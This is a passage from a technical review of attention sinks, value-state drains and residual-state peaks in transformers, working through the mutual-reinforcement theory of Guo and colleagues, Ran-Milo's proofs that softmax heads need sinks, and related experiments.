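Guo and colleagues also trained a model on sequences without a start token. Triggers and delimiters seemed to become sinks instead of the first character, which fits the observation that the head never has to copy a trigger. Line breaks may be suitable for a similar reason. In Shakespeare's verse, a capital letter usually follows a line break and a trigger rarely does, so the head seldom has to copy the break.

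Large models behave differently. OLMo has no start token either, but its first token almost always becomes a sink. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the words of a short test phrase, the sink stayed at the first position, even though the word there does not usually open a sentence.

Depth probably explains the difference. In the one-layer model, the first character's value state comes directly from that character and its position, and the head needs it whenever the second character is a trigger. In a deep model, the early layers can turn any first token into nearly the same large-norm vector, which later heads can use as a sink.

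### Residual-state peaks in deeper models

The one-layer model has an attention sink and a value-state drain but no residual-state peak. Guo and colleagues found no peak in two-layer models either, but they did find one in models with three or more layers. The smallest architecture with a clear peak had two full layers followed by an extra MLP.

Zeroing the first layer of that model returned the start token's residual norm to an ordinary level, along with its attention logits and value state in the second layer. The peak in residual norm therefore seems to contribute to the attention sink, although zeroing a whole layer also removes everything else it computes. In a more specific test on Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the MLP of either of the first two layers was enough to remove the peak.

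The peak also depends on the optimizer. With Adam, the length of the start token's residual vector grew linearly during training. When Guo and colleagues switched to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradient, the peak disappeared but the attention sinks remained. Switching to ReLU attention also removed the peak.

They propose that the difference comes from the normalization step before each head. Since normalization discards length, making an already long vector longer hardly changes the loss, and the gradient that lengthens it becomes very small. In a simplified model where $m$ is the length of the vector in the relevant direction, they derive

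$$\frac{dm}{dt} = O\!\left(\frac{\log t}{\sqrt{t}\, m^3}\right).$$

SGD's steps shrink along with this gradient. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so its steps stay about as large as the learning rate. Suppose the gradient is exactly $\log t/(\sqrt{t}\,m^3)$, $m$ starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.3. After 10,000 steps, SGD would bring $m$ to about 6.5, whereas Adam could bring it close to 3,000. Guo and colleagues simulated both optimizers with this formula and found that $m$ grew linearly under Adam after a warm-up phase but remained small under SGD. They present this as a potential mechanism, and the simulation does not test whether the gradients in the real network follow the formula.

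The SGD result shows that sinks can exist without residual-state peaks, even if the two reinforce each other in a model trained with Adam. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* reaches a similar conclusion by changing the architecture. It reports that massive activations and sinks occur together mainly because of pre-norm, which places normalization before each component, and that they decouple without it. The toy's peaks also differ from those in Llama 3.1 8B, where the start token's vector shrinks to ordinary length in the last layer. In the three-layer toy, the other tokens' vectors become longer instead.

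### What the small model leaves out

The small transformer has only one head, so no other component can take over when that head is removed, and the loss after triggers rises sharply. A large model may have several heads that can do the same job, so removing one could have little effect even where it is active. A similar experiment would then underestimate that head's role.

The triggers are also unusually simple, since each is a single character, the same in every sequence and known in advance. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B responds to the preceding token instead, and a head that responds to code may depend on a combination of features spread over many tokens. For heads like these, researchers must find the trigger before they can divide the positions into two groups and compare the losses.

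The biggest simplification is that the MLP alone can make the best possible prediction at every non-trigger token. The head can only make those predictions worse, so training favors keeping it dormant there. Ran-Milo later made this requirement explicit in a task where the model must output the average of the earlier content at the trigger and a zero vector everywhere else. In ordinary language, earlier words help predict almost every next word, and a head may slightly improve predictions at many positions. Whether training makes a head dormant at those positions would depend on how that small benefit compares with the disturbance the head causes, and neither task includes such cases.

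## How attention to the first token and a small value norm reinforce each other

Guo and colleagues explain the attention sink in their small transformer by a feedback loop they call mutual reinforcement. If the start token's value state cannot disturb the prediction, training moves more attention onto that token. Once the token receives most of the attention, its value state reaches the output almost undiluted, so training removes the harmful part and the value state shrinks. The smaller value state makes the start token an even better place to put attention. The loop settles when all non-trigger tokens have large and nearly identical attention logits on the start token.

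The loop requires two conditions. First, the model must be able to predict the next token without the head, so that the head's output can only worsen the prediction at that position. Second, the other tokens' value states must be useful elsewhere, since training could otherwise shrink all of them and leave the attention unchanged. The Bigram-Backcopy task meets the first condition because the MLP learns the bigram statistics, and the second because the model must copy characters after triggers.

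### The simplified model

Guo and colleagues analyse a late stage of training, after about step 200, when the MLP has learned the bigram probabilities and the head has roughly learned where to attend. They hard-code both behaviours and let only the start token's logits and value state change.

Let $v$ be the current character, which is not a trigger, and let $p_v$ be the list of true probabilities for the next character. There are $M$ tokens besides the start token, and the character $k$ occurs $M_k$ times among them. The head gives the start token a logit of $\alpha_v$ and every other token a logit of zero. The model treats value states as direct additions to the 64 output logits. The start token's value state is a vector $\beta$, while the value state of character $k$ adds $\xi_k$ to the logit of $k$ and nothing to the others. The model's output is then

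$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha_v}}{e^{\alpha_v}+M}\,\beta + \sum_{k} \frac{M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha_v}+M}\,\mathbf{e}_k,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_k$ is the vector with a one in place $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

The first term comes from the MLP and would give the correct prediction by itself, because the final softmax turns $\log p_v$ back into $p_v$. The second term is the start token's value state multiplied by its share of the attention. The third term is the head's contribution from all the other characters. At a non-trigger, this contribution is noise that raises the predicted probability of characters that are frequent in the sequence.

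Suppose that "o" accounts for 20 of 255 other tokens and that $\xi_o = 10$. If $\alpha_v = 0$, the noise raises the logit of "o" by $200/256 = 0.78$, which multiplies its odds relative to a character absent from the sequence by 2.2. At $\alpha_v = 5$, the start token receives 37 per cent of the attention and the odds are 1.6 times what they should be. At $\alpha_v = 8$, it receives 92 per cent and the odds are about 6 per cent too high.

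### Why attention to the start token grows

Theorem 2 of Guo and colleagues has three parts, all about gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Part (a) fixes the start token's value state at a vector whose 64 entries are equal. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit changes no prediction. Raising $\alpha_v$ therefore only dilutes the noise.

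The gradient of the loss gives the speed at which $\alpha_v$ rises:

$$\frac{d\alpha_v}{dt} = \frac{\pi_v\, e^{\alpha_v}}{(e^{\alpha_v}+M)^2} \sum_k (l_{vk}-p_{vk})\,M_k\,\xi_k.$$

Here $\pi_v$ is the frequency of character $v$, and $l_{vk}$ is the probability the model gives to $k$ as the next character. The sum is positive because the noise inflates the probability of characters with the largest $M_k\xi_k$.

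To solve the equation, let $u = e^{\alpha_v}$, so that $du/dt = u\,d\alpha_v/dt$. When the noise is weak, the errors $l_{vk}-p_{vk}$ are proportional to $1/(u+M)$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx C\,\frac{u^2}{(u+M)^3} \approx \frac{C}{u} \quad \text{when } u \text{ is much larger than } M.$$

The constant $C$ is $\pi_v$ times the variance of $M_k\xi_k$ over the characters that can follow $v$. Multiplying both sides by $u$ shows that $u^2$ grows at the constant rate $2C$. Hence $u$ grows like the square root of training time, and

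$$\alpha_v(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2C).$$

Growth slows because each increase in attention removes some of the noise driving that growth. The second term stays constant, so the logits of different characters rise together. If one character is a hundred times rarer than another and they are otherwise alike, its logit lags by only about 2.3. Guo and colleagues call this pattern sink-logits concentration.

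When $e^{\alpha_v}$ is well above $M$, the square-root law applies, and raising $\alpha_v$ by 3 takes $e^6$, or about 400, times as much training. The law does not yet apply at an $\alpha_v$ of 5, because $e^5$ is 148, less than the 255 other tokens. According to the fuller formula, $\alpha_v$ grows fastest when $e^{\alpha_v}$ equals half of $M$, which here means an $\alpha_v$ of about 4.8. It grows about 26 times more slowly at 8 than at 5, and about 320 times more slowly at 11 than at 8. The rise from 5 to 8, which takes the first token's share of the attention from 37 to 92 per cent, is therefore fairly quick, and growth becomes extremely slow only later.

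The proof shows that a constant value state reinforces the sink, but the result does not depend on its being small, as Guo and colleagues' description suggests. The size of the constant drops out of the equation, so a large constant vector would attract attention just as well, as long as it left the predictions unchanged. The result also requires some uncertainty about the next character. If only "u" can follow "q", noise cannot alter the prediction after "q", so the variance is zero and $\alpha_q$ does not grow. The theorem's stated conditions do not exclude this case.

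### Why the start token's value state shrinks

Part (b) holds the logits fixed at a common value $\alpha$ and lets the value state change. Its coordinate for character $k$ follows

$$\frac{d\beta_k}{dt} = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_v \pi_v\,(p_{vk}-l_{vk}),$$

where the sum runs over the non-trigger characters. If the model predicts $k$ too often, $\beta_k$ falls. The fraction in front is the start token's share of the attention, so a stronger sink corrects its value state faster. Close to the solution the speed depends on the square of that share, which makes it about six times higher at 92 per cent than at 37 per cent.

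The true and the predicted probabilities both sum to one, so the changes to the 64 coordinates always cancel and their average $\bar\beta(0)$ never moves. The value state converges to

$$\beta^* = \big[\bar\beta(0) + e^{-\alpha}\bar{B}\big]\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha}\,(M_1\xi_1,\dots,M_V\xi_V),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\bar B$ is the average of the $M_k\xi_k$, and $V$ is the number of characters. When $\alpha$ is large, only the constant vector $\bar\beta(0)\,\mathbf{1}$ remains.

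This vector is much shorter than the original. If the coordinates of $\beta$ start as independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, its norm is about $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The average of 64 such numbers is typically about $1/8$ in size, and a vector with $1/8$ in all 64 places has norm 1. In general, the norm falls to about $1/\sqrt{V}$ of its initial value.

Nothing in this argument pushes the remaining constant to zero, because a constant does no harm. Similarly, in a simulation where Guo and colleagues trained the simplified model with a learnable MLP, the start token's value state became a substantial fixed vector. It went to zero only when they multiplied $\beta$ by an additional learnable matrix. The MLP can presumably learn to subtract a fixed vector, so shrinking that vector would not lower the loss. A value state close to zero, such as the one in Llama 3.1 8B, therefore needs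 a further cause. One candidate is weight decay, which pulls all of a model's parameters towards zero during training, but the theorem does not include it.

### Where training can stop

In part (c), both the logits and the value state can change. Guo and colleagues show that the gradient is zero at every point of the form

$$\alpha_v = \alpha \text{ for all } v, \qquad \beta_k = c - e^{-\alpha}M_k\xi_k,$$

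for any numbers $\alpha$ and $c$. Inserting this into the output formula gives the head's total contribution to the logit of $k$:

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta_k + M_k\xi_k}{e^{\alpha}+M} = \frac{e^{\alpha}c}{e^{\alpha}+M}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $k$. The start token's value state has cancelled the noise up to a constant, the predictions are exactly right, and the loss is as low as it can be. For the letter "o" in the earlier example, the cancellation requires these values:

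| $\alpha$ | Attention to the start token | Noise in the logit of "o" | Value of $\beta_o - c$ that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.78 | −200 |
| 5 | 37% | 0.50 | −1.35 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.06 | −0.07 |

The first row has no attention sink or value-state drain, because the start token receives no more attention than any other token and a huge value state cancels the noise. The loss is the same in all three rows, so the theorem does not prove that joint training ends in a strong sink. Parts (a) and (b) cannot prove it either, since each holds one half of the loop fixed. If $\beta$ canceled the noise early, $\alpha$ would stop growing. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and report that models trained on the task still tend to end with a large $\alpha$.

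Much of this gap may arise because the theorem treats the counts $M_k$ as the same at every position and in every sequence. In practice, "o" might occur 15 times in one sequence and 25 times in another, and a fixed $\beta$ can cancel only the average noise. With five more occurrences than average, an error of $50/256 = 0.20$ remains in the logit of "o" at $\alpha = 0$, but only 0.015 at $\alpha = 8$. The number of earlier tokens also varies from one to 255 within each sequence, so a value state large enough to cancel the noise at the end would make the predictions near the beginning worse. More attention to a small value state reduces the error in all of these cases, so variation in the counts favours a strong sink.

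The other simplification, ignoring the loss on triggers, matters less. A head that copies well gives the start token almost no attention at a trigger, so $\beta$ has little effect there.

The cancellation also suggests that in trained models, the start token's value state, apart from the constant, should point against the value states of ordinary tokens. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports this opposition in an 8B Llama model. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found small sink value norms across a range of architectures and sizes, with slightly negative cosines between the sink's value state and those of other tokens. *Contribution Weights* presents the opposition as contrary to the usual view that sink value states are merely small, but part (c) implies that a strong sink's value state should be both small and opposed to the others. When $\alpha$ is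 large, the cancellation should make little practical difference. Consistent with this, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports a negligible drop in performance after setting the first token's value state to zero in every head.

### How closely training follows the theorem

In the one-layer transformer of Guo and colleagues, the gap between the start token's logit and those of the other tokens grew roughly logarithmically from training step 1,000 to step 10,000. It then grew faster before levelling off near step 100,000. The simplified model gave similar curves.

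This is only moderate support for the theorem. The plots are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they show the shape of the curve but not the coefficient of ½, which would mean an increase of 1.15 for every tenfold increase in training time. They also cover only one tenfold range of training time, which makes it hard to distinguish a logarithm from other slowly growing curves.

A larger difficulty is that the theorem assumes gradient flow, while the experiments used Adam. Under gradient flow, $\alpha$ grows slowly because its gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$. Adam rescales gradients, which largely cancels this shrinkage, so $\alpha$ should grow faster than logarithmically. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) shows a comparable effect in a simpler setting, where softmax attention concentrated on one token sooner with normalized gradients than with plain gradient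 descent. Faster growth under Adam might explain the acceleration after step 10,000, but it would leave the earlier logarithmic growth unexplained.

### When concentrated attention drains a value state

Later work has examined the loop outside the Bigram-Backcopy task. One step holds in any attention head. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$, the gradient for the value state of token $j$ is

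$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\, g_i.$$

A token that many later positions attend to also accumulates gradients from them. Bu and colleagues argue that the sink's value state therefore receives nearly the full gradient, which drives its norm towards zero, while other tokens' value states receive hardly any.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, measured how strongly gradients concentrate at the first token in two models they trained and in four public models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The gradient at the normalized input to the attention layer was typically 10 to 100 times as large at the first token as the average over the next 31 tokens, and most of the excess came through the keys and especially the value states. The public models' original training gradients are not available, so their gradients were measured after training. *Attention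 Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) followed a model through its training checkpoints and found that the first token's value gradients became large in the middle-to-late layers, the same layers where attention sinks emerged.

These measurements support the idea that training puts unusually strong pressure on a sink's value state. They don't show whether that pressure shortens or lengthens the vector, because a large gradient can do either.

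In fact, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analyse a model in which it lengthens the relevant part. They train the attention logits and the value states together, which Guo and colleagues do only in part (c). A single head has to push its output towards one fixed correct answer. Let $a_i$ be the attention on token $i$, $s_i$ its logit, and $z_i$ the amount by which its value state supports the correct answer. Up to a common positive factor, gradient flow gives

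$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} \propto a_i, \qquad \frac{ds_i}{dt} \propto a_i\Big(z_i - \sum_j a_j z_j\Big).$$

A token with above-average support gains attention, and a token with more attention gains support faster. If all tokens start with equal attention, the one with the highest initial $z_i$ eventually receives all of it. Varre and colleagues prove this for the logistic loss, a standard loss for two-way classification, and argue that attention sinks can form this way. In their experiments on an induction task, a sink formed with softmax attention but not with two alternatives that do not normalize the attention weights.

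The winning token in their model ends up with the largest support for the answer, so this is a feedback loop without a value-state drain. The loss in their model rewards the head for adding a useful vector, whereas in Guo and colleagues' model the head can only disturb a prediction that is already correct. Concentrated attention can arise in both models, but only Guo and colleagues' model explains why the sink's value state becomes small.

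Controlled experiments by Fesser and colleagues are consistent with this distinction. In one task, a flag marked tokens where the model should make little or no update. The closer the required update was to zero, the more pronounced the sink became, and its value state collapsed. Sinks formed more slowly when flagged tokens were rare, which matches the factor $\pi_v$ in the equation for $\alpha_v$. In a second task, the head had to broadcast information from one token to many others. Attention again concentrated on a single token, but its value state stayed as large as those of ordinary content tokens.

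*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained the same eight-layer softmax model with the loss applied either at every position or only at the position of the final answer, using three random seeds for each. The first token received an average of 31.6 per cent of the attention when the loss covered every position, but only 4.9 per cent when it covered just the final answer. The model recalled the requested information about equally well in both cases (32.0 and 33.3 per cent), so the sink was not helping with recall.

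Mutual reinforcement should produce a difference in this direction, because a position without a loss adds much less pressure to remove noise, though in a deep model its vector can still affect the answer through later layers. But the results were less regular than the theory suggests. With the loss at every position, the first token received more than 40 per cent of the attention in two seeds and only 8.9 per cent in the third.

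The theory also does little to predict where in a network sinks should form. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters through training and found no heads in the first two layers that attended mainly to the beginning-of-sequence marker. It proposes that doing nothing becomes useful to a head only after earlier layers have mixed information between tokens, and that any theory of sinks must predict this. That requirement seems too strong, because the Bigram-Backcopy transformer forms a sink in its only layer, and Guo and colleagues found many sink heads in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Still, a complete theory would have to explain why some models have sinks in their first layers and others do not.

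In their survey, Su and colleagues list the feedback loop as one of several explanations for how sinks arise, and say the mechanisms that reduce value norms are still unclear. Ran-Milo asks whether a softmax head could do such a task without a sink, setting aside how the head is trained.

### From attention sinks to residual-state peaks

Guo and colleagues' theorem covers a model with no normalization and no deeper layers, so it cannot produce a residual-state peak. Their explanation of the peaks through Adam rests on a separate calculation, in which they split the first token's residual vector into $m\,\eta + \varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the direction that gives the token its high attention logits and low value states in later layers, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Both have length 1, and $\rho$ measures their overlap. After normalization, the logit is

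$$\alpha_v = \tilde\alpha_v\,\frac{m+\rho}{\sqrt{m^2+2m\rho+1}},$$

where $\tilde\alpha_v$ is the largest value that the logit can approach as $m$ grows.

As long as the sink is strengthening, the gradient consistently pushes $m$ upwards, but increasing $m$ soon has little effect on the logit. With $\rho = 0.1$, the logit reaches 74 per cent of its maximum at $m = 1$ and 99.5 per cent at $m = 10$. SGD stalls as the gradient shrinks, whereas Adam keeps lengthening the vector.

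The gradient probably fades faster than the bound of $\log t/(\sqrt{t}\,m^3)$, because by part (a), $d\alpha/dt$ falls like $1/t$ instead of $1/\sqrt{t}$. With this correction and the same constants as before, SGD would bring $m$ to about 2.7 after 10,000 steps instead of 6.5, which sharpens the contrast with Adam. However, the simulation treats $m$ as a parameter that the optimizer adjusts directly, whereas in a transformer the vector's length depends on weights that also process every other token.

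Other experiments link Adam to extreme activations. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), SGD produced fewer outliers than Adam on an image-classification network, even though both learned at the same speed. This makes it less likely that SGD avoids outliers merely by training more slowly. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before calculating their running averages, so that the rescaling no longer acts on the model's own coordinates. This removed the outliers almost entirely, as measured by kurtosis, which is high when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest.

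Kurtosis does not measure the vector's length, though. OrthoAdam also keeps steps from shrinking, so by Guo and colleagues' argument the first token's vector could still grow long, with its length spread over many coordinates. The experiment therefore explains why a few fixed coordinates hold the extreme values, but it doesn't show whether Adam's constant steps make the vector grow longer.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that the concentrated gradients themselves cause massive activations. The normalization before each attention layer divides by the size of the residual vector, so a vector 100 times as long passes back gradients about a hundredth as large. On this account, massive activations shrink the large gradients that collect at the sink before they reach earlier layers. To test this, they trained models with V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients flowing back through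 value states. Attention sinks remained, but massive activations were much smaller. A control that altered only the backward pass had the same effect, which is strong evidence that the gradients at the sink help to cause massive activations.

Their explanation and the one based on Adam can both be partly right. Guo and colleagues' models kept their sinks under SGD but formed no peaks. Gradients presumably still concentrated at the sinks, so concentrated gradients are probably insufficient without an optimizer like Adam. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) adds that the gradient account gives a reason for the activation to reach a certain size but no penalty for exceeding it, so it cannot predict that massive activations grow and then shrink during training.

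*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes their growth to weight decay, but an earlier experiment points the other way. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), subtitled *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, trained Llama-style models with and without it:

| Weight decay | Attention sink ratio | Size of massive activations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
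| 0 | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |

Without weight decay, massive activations were about three times as large. The Adam account would predict this, since weight decay counteracts steady growth in the weights that lengthen the vector, but the account does not explain why the sink ratio also fell. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found the opposite when it kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it during training: the sink ratio rose to 56.8 per cent and the massive activations shrank to 2,870. The size of massive activations is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a model's heads attend to the first token.

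## Why a softmax head that acts only on a trigger needs a sink

Mutual reinforcement explains how training can produce an attention sink, but a different training method might produce a head that does the same job without one. Ran-Milo showed that this is impossible for a single softmax head on a simple task. The closer the head comes to solving the task, the closer its attention to the start token must come to 1 at every position without a trigger.

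### The task and the one-layer theorem

Each sequence in Ran-Milo's task contains a start token, one trigger and some ordinary tokens. A token is a vector whose first three coordinates are flags that mark it as one of these three types. The remaining coordinates, of which there are at least two, hold random content, except in the start token, where they are zero. The trigger can stand at any position $j$ after the first. At the trigger, the head must output the mean of all tokens after the start token, including the trigger itself. Everywhere else it must output zero:

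$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i = j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the start token is followed by the ordinary token (0, 0, 1, 0.6, −0.2) and the trigger (0, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.4). The head must output zero at the first two positions and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1) at the third.

The task imitates heads such as the code head in Llama 2 and the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. Ran-Milo expects nearly the same analysis to cover heads that retrieve one marked token, as the apostrophe head does, but has not proved this.

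The error $\eta$ of a model is the largest distance between its output and the target, over all possible sequences and all positions. Theorem 1 concerns a single layer with one softmax head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level below which every such model satisfies

$$a_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{at all non-trigger positions } i,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sequences. The theorem holds for any weights with such a low error, however they were found.

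### Why ordinary tokens cannot take the spare attention

The proof first bounds the start token's value state $v_1$. At position 1 the head can attend only to the start token, so its output is $v_1$. The target at that position is zero, so $\|v_1\| \le \eta$. The task therefore requires a value-state drain, regardless of what happens during training.

The next step shows that each ordinary token's contribution to the output must be small by itself, rather than cancelled by contributions from other ordinary tokens. Let $z$ be an ordinary token immediately after the start token. The output at $z$ is $a_{21}v_1 + a_{22}v_z$, and since both this sum and $v_1$ have norm at most $\eta$, $a_{22}\|v_z\|$ is at most $2\eta$. Adding tokens to a softmax can only lower the weights of the existing tokens, so the same bound holds for $z$'s attention to itself in any longer sequence. A similar argument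 with three tokens shows that whenever one ordinary token attends to another, the contribution has norm at most $4\eta$.

A contribution $a_{ik}v_k$ can be small because the attention is small or because the value state is small. Suppose the head has small value states and leaves a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens. Then at least one ordinary token receives some minimum weight $\gamma$, and its value state has norm at most $4\eta/\gamma$, which vanishes as the error goes to zero. If this happens in a fixed fraction of sequences, two of the tokens with vanishing value states, $z$ and $z'$, differ by a fixed amount in one content coordinate and agree in all others.

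The contradiction appears when each of these tokens is placed between the start token and a trigger. The two required outputs differ by $(z-z')/2$. But the start token and the ordinary token contribute almost nothing, so the head can output only a multiple of the trigger's value state. Replacing $z$ with $z'$ may change that output's length but not its direction. Because there are at least two content coordinates, the proof can choose one for which the required difference does not lie along this direction. The head's error then cannot shrink to zero.

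After the trigger, the head cannot use the trigger as a sink for its spare attention, because a trigger at position 2 has to be copied in full, which requires a value state of norm at least $1-2\eta$. With an error of 0.01, later positions can give the trigger at most 4.1 per cent of their attention. In the Bigram-Backcopy task, the head never copies a trigger, so triggers remain available as extra sinks.

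*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) derives the theorem from a more general result, using a finite set of test sequences. It adds that for the error to be exactly zero, the start token would have to receive all the attention at every non-trigger position. Since no softmax weight can be exactly zero, a softmax head can approach a perfect solution but never reach it. Logits that keep growing slowly late in training are consistent with this.

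### ReLU attention can simply switch off

Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax weights unchanged, as *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) notes in a proof. Unlike a ReLU head, a softmax head therefore cannot become dormant by lowering all its logits together. Theorem 3 gives a ReLU head that solves Ran-Milo's task with no error and no attention to the start token.

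Let $f_i$ be the trigger flag of token $i$ and $g_i$ its ordinary-token flag. The ReLU head gives token $k$ the weight

$$a_{ik} = \frac{\max\{0,\; f_i\,(f_k+g_k)\}}{i-1} \quad \text{for } i>1.$$

At a non-trigger position, $f_i$ and all the weights are zero. At the trigger, every token after the start token receives a weight of $1/(i-1)$, which produces the required mean. The division by $i-1$ is built into this form of attention and makes averaging easier, but the zeros at non-trigger positions do not depend on it.

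A softmax head can imitate this switch by using one token as a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* shows that when the first token's value state is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

$$o_i \approx (1-a_{i1})\sum_{k>1}\tilde a_{ik}v_k, \qquad 1-a_{i1} = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_{k>1}e^{s_{ik}} - s_{i1}\Big),$$

where the weights $\tilde a_{ik}$ sum to one over the other tokens and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The factor $1-a_{i1}$ works as a gate. In the earlier example with 100 other tokens, the gate is $\sigma(4.6-7.5)$, or about 0.05.

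Ran-Milo trained softmax and ReLU heads on sequences of 16 tokens with 16 coordinates each, stopping when the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. On 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, the softmax head put nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position, with very little variation between sequences. The ReLU head put almost no attention on the start token at those positions and was about as accurate.

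The experiment goes beyond what the proof guarantees, because the proof's constants are loose. Suppose a head with an error of 0.01 leaves a total of 5 per cent of its attention on 15 ordinary tokens. At least one of them receives 0.33 per cent or more, and the proof guarantees only that its value state has a norm of at most 12. The tokens have a typical norm of 2.3, so this bound does not rule out anything. The trained head nevertheless formed a strong sink at about this level of error.

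### Several layers

Theorem 2 extends the result to several layers, but in a much weaker form. For sequences with the trigger at position 3 or later, it guarantees with high probability that at least one layer has a strong sink at one or more non-trigger positions. It does not identify the layer, and the proof concerns only position 2.

In this model, each layer has one head, no MLP and no residual connection, so the final output at position 2 is a weighted average of the first two tokens, multiplied by the value matrices of all the layers. The second token's weight is the product of its attention to itself in each of the $D$ layers. If no layer gives the start token more than $1-\varepsilon$ of position 2's attention, this weight is at least $\varepsilon^D$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and four layers, it could be as small as six millionths, so the argument works only when the error is around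 one in a million. At ordinary error levels, many weak sinks could be enough. For example, if ten layers each gave the start token half of position 2's attention, the second token's weight would fall to 0.1 per cent.

The missing residual connection also changes what a sink does. Each layer replaces a token's vector, so a head that makes the token attend to the start token erases the token's own content. In a real transformer, a dormant head leaves that content intact. Theorem 1 describes dormant heads better because it concerns what a single head adds.

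Ran-Milo's experiments with deeper models did include residual connections. In a model with two layers of two heads, all four heads formed strong sinks. A model with four layers of four heads had at least one sink head in each layer, but one head in the last layer gave the start token almost no attention. ReLU versions of both models had no sinks. The theorem requires far fewer sinks than the softmax models formed, so the rest presumably result from a bias in training.

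A study of GPT-2 provides indirect support for the view that sinks serve a function. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, by Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, traces the model's sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's processing of position information, and structure in the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these components still form sinks. Ran-Milo suggests that training finds another way to build the sink because the model needs it. But mutual reinforcement would produce the same result even if sink-free solutions existed.

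### Two heads or an MLP can avoid the sink

The one-layer theorem does not hold for a layer with two heads, because one head can cancel the other. If both heads spread their attention evenly at non-triggers, and the second head's value matrix is the negative of the first's, their outputs there cancel exactly. At the trigger, the first head averages the tokens after the start token, while the second attends to the start token and adds almost nothing. This layer can solve Ran-Milo's task to any accuracy, yet when position 16 is not the trigger, each head gives the start token only a sixteenth of its attention there.

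An MLP after the head can also remove unwanted output. Let $h$ be one coordinate of the head's output, written to an otherwise empty coordinate of the residual stream, and let $B$ be larger than any value of $|h|$. With the trigger flag $f$, the MLP can add

$$-\max(0,\,h-Bf) + \max(0,\,-h-Bf),$$

which equals $-h$ when the flag is 0 and zero when it is 1. The theorem thus applies to a head that must be silent by itself, and does not prove that a whole transformer needs a sink. The four sink heads in the two-layer model suggest that training does not readily find the cancelling solution, even when two heads are available.

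The worst-case error is another strong assumption, because it counts a failure at a single trigger as heavily as failure everywhere. Ordinary training minimises average error, which a head can keep low by shrinking all its value states if triggers are very rare. This fits the flagged-token task of Fesser and colleagues, where sinks formed more slowly when nearly all tokens were flagged, leaving few positions to update, than when about half were. Having fewer positions to update reduces the pressure to keep ordinary value states large, and so the need for a sink. The exact-zero target seems to matter less, since sinks also formed in that task when the required output was only small, although no theorem shows that they were necessary there.

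### How small the sink's value state must be

Real heads only come close to zero output, so it helps to know what a short output implies. A lemma in *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) starts from a sink whose value state has norm at most $r$, while the other value states have norm at least $\mu$. If the weighted average of those other value states has norm at least $c\mu$, an output shorter than $\delta$ requires

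$$a_{is} \ge 1 - \frac{\delta + r}{c\,\mu},$$

where $s$ is the sink. With $r = 0.1$, $\mu = 10$ and $\delta = 0.6$, the sink must receive at least 93 per cent of the attention if the other value states all point the same way ($c = 1$). But 100 perpendicular value states of norm 10, averaged equally, give a vector of norm only 1. Then $c$ is 0.1, and the bound falls to 30 per cent. Spreading attention over many unrelated tokens is therefore a crude alternative to a sink. Ran-Milo's proof excludes it by requiring the same head to output zero in very short sequences, where there is little to average.

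Fesser and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction, from strong attention to a small value state. Suppose a group of positions all give token $s$ at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their attention, their outputs have norm at most $\delta$, and no value state has norm above $V_{\max}$. Then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If all the attention goes to $s$, the output is $v_s$, so it is exactly zero only if $v_s$ is zero. If 5 per cent of the attention goes elsewhere and $V_{\max}$ is 10, $v_s$ can have a norm of up to 0.53 and the output can still be zero, provided that the weighted contribution of $v_s$ cancels those of the other tokens.

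The small opposing value states found in trained models fit within this margin. *Contribution Weights* set the first token's value state to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8B Llama model. The outputs of heads that had been adding little then turned towards the directions of the content tokens, as expected if the sink had been cancelling part of those tokens' contribution.

### Sinks that carry a shared vector

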